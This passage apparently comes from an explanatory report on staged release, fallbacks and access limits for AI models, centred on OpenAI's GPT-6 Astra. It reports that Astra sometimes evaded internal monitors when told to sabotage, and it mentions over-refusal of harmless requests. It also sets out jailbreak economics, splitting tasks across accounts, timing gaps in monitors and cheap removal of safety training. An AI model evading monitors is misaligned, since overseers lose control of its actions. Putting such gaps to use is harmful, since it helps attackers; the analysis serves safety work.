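| Stop at the first failure | 95% | 26% |
| Stop at the second | 80% | 4% |
| Stop at the third | 58% | 0.4% |

If each failure costs a customer $100, it is reasonable to stop the trial at the second failure. The trial would cost customers at most about $300 on average, compared with $30,000 for a month of full release. Setting the rule in advance also makes the second failure harder to explain away.

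A staged release can help prevent a single catastrophic harm only if the developer also counts near misses. Suppose the failure is a disaster that happens once in 100 million uses. It would have only a 0.3 percent chance of happening during the 30-day trial at 1 percent of traffic. After a full release, it would happen after 100 days on average. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at 1 percent of traffic, the developer would have to run the trial for about 82 years, and even then would stop the release only after the disaster had happened.

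The trial also has to resemble later use. If the developer picks 1 percent of customers at random, it has a 99 percent chance of missing the one freight firm with mixed-currency invoices. Picking 1 percent of requests from every customer would include some of that firm's invoices. Neither method would include criminals who wait for the full release, and malware written during the trial might not be used until months later.

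### Automatic fallback

A fallback is what the system does instead of continuing when an input is outside the tested range. It might refuse, stop or pass the task to a person. The developer needs a way to detect such inputs and a fallback that is safe.

The freight firm could put a detector for mixed-currency invoices in front of its AI invoice reader. Of 10,000 invoices, 2,000 mix currencies. If the detector catches 98 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, a clerk gets 2,040 invoices and the AI reader gets 7,960. The reader misreads only the 40 mixed-currency invoices the detector missed, so its error rate falls from 20 percent to 0.5 percent.

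This works because the firm knows what to look for. A detector built around known weaknesses will miss new ones, and an input the system can't handle may look ordinary. Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave some in neither the old database nor the new one.

### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI used several of these limits in September 2026, after finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that a small group of testers would get the advanced abilities first and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. The announcement gives no failure rate at which the company would halt this expansion. OpenAI chose the early users partly because they were trustworthy, so good results with them are weak evidence that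 the safeguards would hold up against criminals.

The fallback has two parts. The first is a set of detectors that monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce harmful content. If they find any, the answer pauses while a second check determines whether to block it. The second part is a monitor, similar to the one OpenAI uses in-house, that looks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. If it flags an action, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

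The second monitor runs at the same time as the model, and OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, it can't connect one request to the next or pause the task automatically. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. Both monitors look for signs of harm and don't check whether an input resembles anything OpenAI has tested.

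### What a 91.5 percent refusal rate means

Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests (95 percent interval: 88.4 to 94.4 percent), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI models wrote the prompts to defeat OpenAI's models, so ordinary users would get harmful answers far less often than the 8.5 percent rate in these tests.

An attacker who keeps trying could have a much higher chance of success than 8.5 percent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker would need 12 attempts on average and would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding within 34. With Sol, 6 attempts would give the same chance. Astra's training would therefore make the attacker need about six times as many attempts, but a program could make them all in minutes.

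The attempts may not be independent. In the extreme case, 8.5 percent of the prompts might work every time and the rest never. That would be a local failure, and an attacker who found one such prompt could reuse or sell it. OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which attackers adjust their approach over several turns and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, but a single refusal rate can't show by how much.

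The jailbreak tests covered five areas, and Astra did worst in cybersecurity, the one area where OpenAI rates it Critical. It refused between 94.7 and 98.3 percent of requests in the four sets on biology and violence. The average of all five is 96 percent, which overstates how safe Astra is in cybersecurity.

These figures exclude the filters OpenAI uses in its products. If the filters independently caught nine in ten of the harmful answers, an attacker would need about 350 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. OpenAI can also impose stricter refusals on a suspicious account or ban it, so many attackers would be caught before making that many attempts. An attacker may also need more than one answer. Getting ten separate harmful answers would take about 1,200 attempts on average with the filters on, and each attempt is another chance for OpenAI to notice.

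Four outside organisations tried to break the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. They could see which safeguard had blocked them, which most attackers cannot. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added further protections in response. The company accepts that some widely reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

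### Limits that people can get around

The same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and reads the browser's stored cookies. A security tester might need it to check a client's defences, and a thief could use it to take over accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the tool for Daybreak Red users, while Sol refused even with Daybreak Blue access. Access tiers avoid the need to guess a user's purpose from the wording of a request, but they depend on how well users are vetted.

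For everyone else, stricter limits also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol. Astra also failed to answer 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent for Sol.

Users can also cross a boundary in small steps. An attacker might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several sessions and accounts. OpenAI says it assesses risk across whole operations and gives its monitors more context for high-risk users. Businesses that build on its models can label requests by end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the business.

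Anthropic and Google also keep their most capable cyber tools behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. That makes it harder for an attacker to switch to another company. But unless the companies share what they know about suspicious users, someone could ask each of them for a different piece of the same attack.

Access limits stop working once someone else has a model's weights. A person with a copy can remove the safeguards, connect the model to any tool and pass it on, and the developer can't monitor or withdraw it. *MAIAM* cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing costs. Safety tests of the published version are therefore weak evidence of how safe the versions people run will be.

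The paper proposes keeping the most advanced weights private but leaving weaker models open, because open weights allow private use, independent auditing and adaptation to neglected languages. Protecting private weights from theft also requires security measures. OpenAI, for example, encrypts saved versions of Astra and restricts outgoing network traffic. If a model's weights will be public, a developer can't use any of the limits in this section to justify a higher capability threshold. The threshold has to be low enough for the most dangerous use anyone could make of the model.

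### Defenders who are shut out

Access limits also keep useful tools from people who protect hospitals, banks and software. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws that could let an intruder gain greater control, all in the core of a popular operating system. Defenders without a comparable tool would find such flaws more slowly, while attackers might have a stolen or unrestricted model.

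OpenAI acknowledged this drawback, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Its researcher Fouad Matin said the same abilities could make attackers more effective if the company released them without safeguards. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it would commit $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Subsidies would help a small hospital that can't afford the tools, but not a volunteer software developer who fails the vetting or is still waiting for a decision.

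Even approved defenders can't use Astra for everything. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed all of OpenAI's test tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws, and about 77 percent of those that imitate an attacker to test a client's defences. It completed only 3.5 percent of the advanced requests, compared with 95 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. A defender with access to both would therefore get more help with those requests from GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though it is the less capable model.
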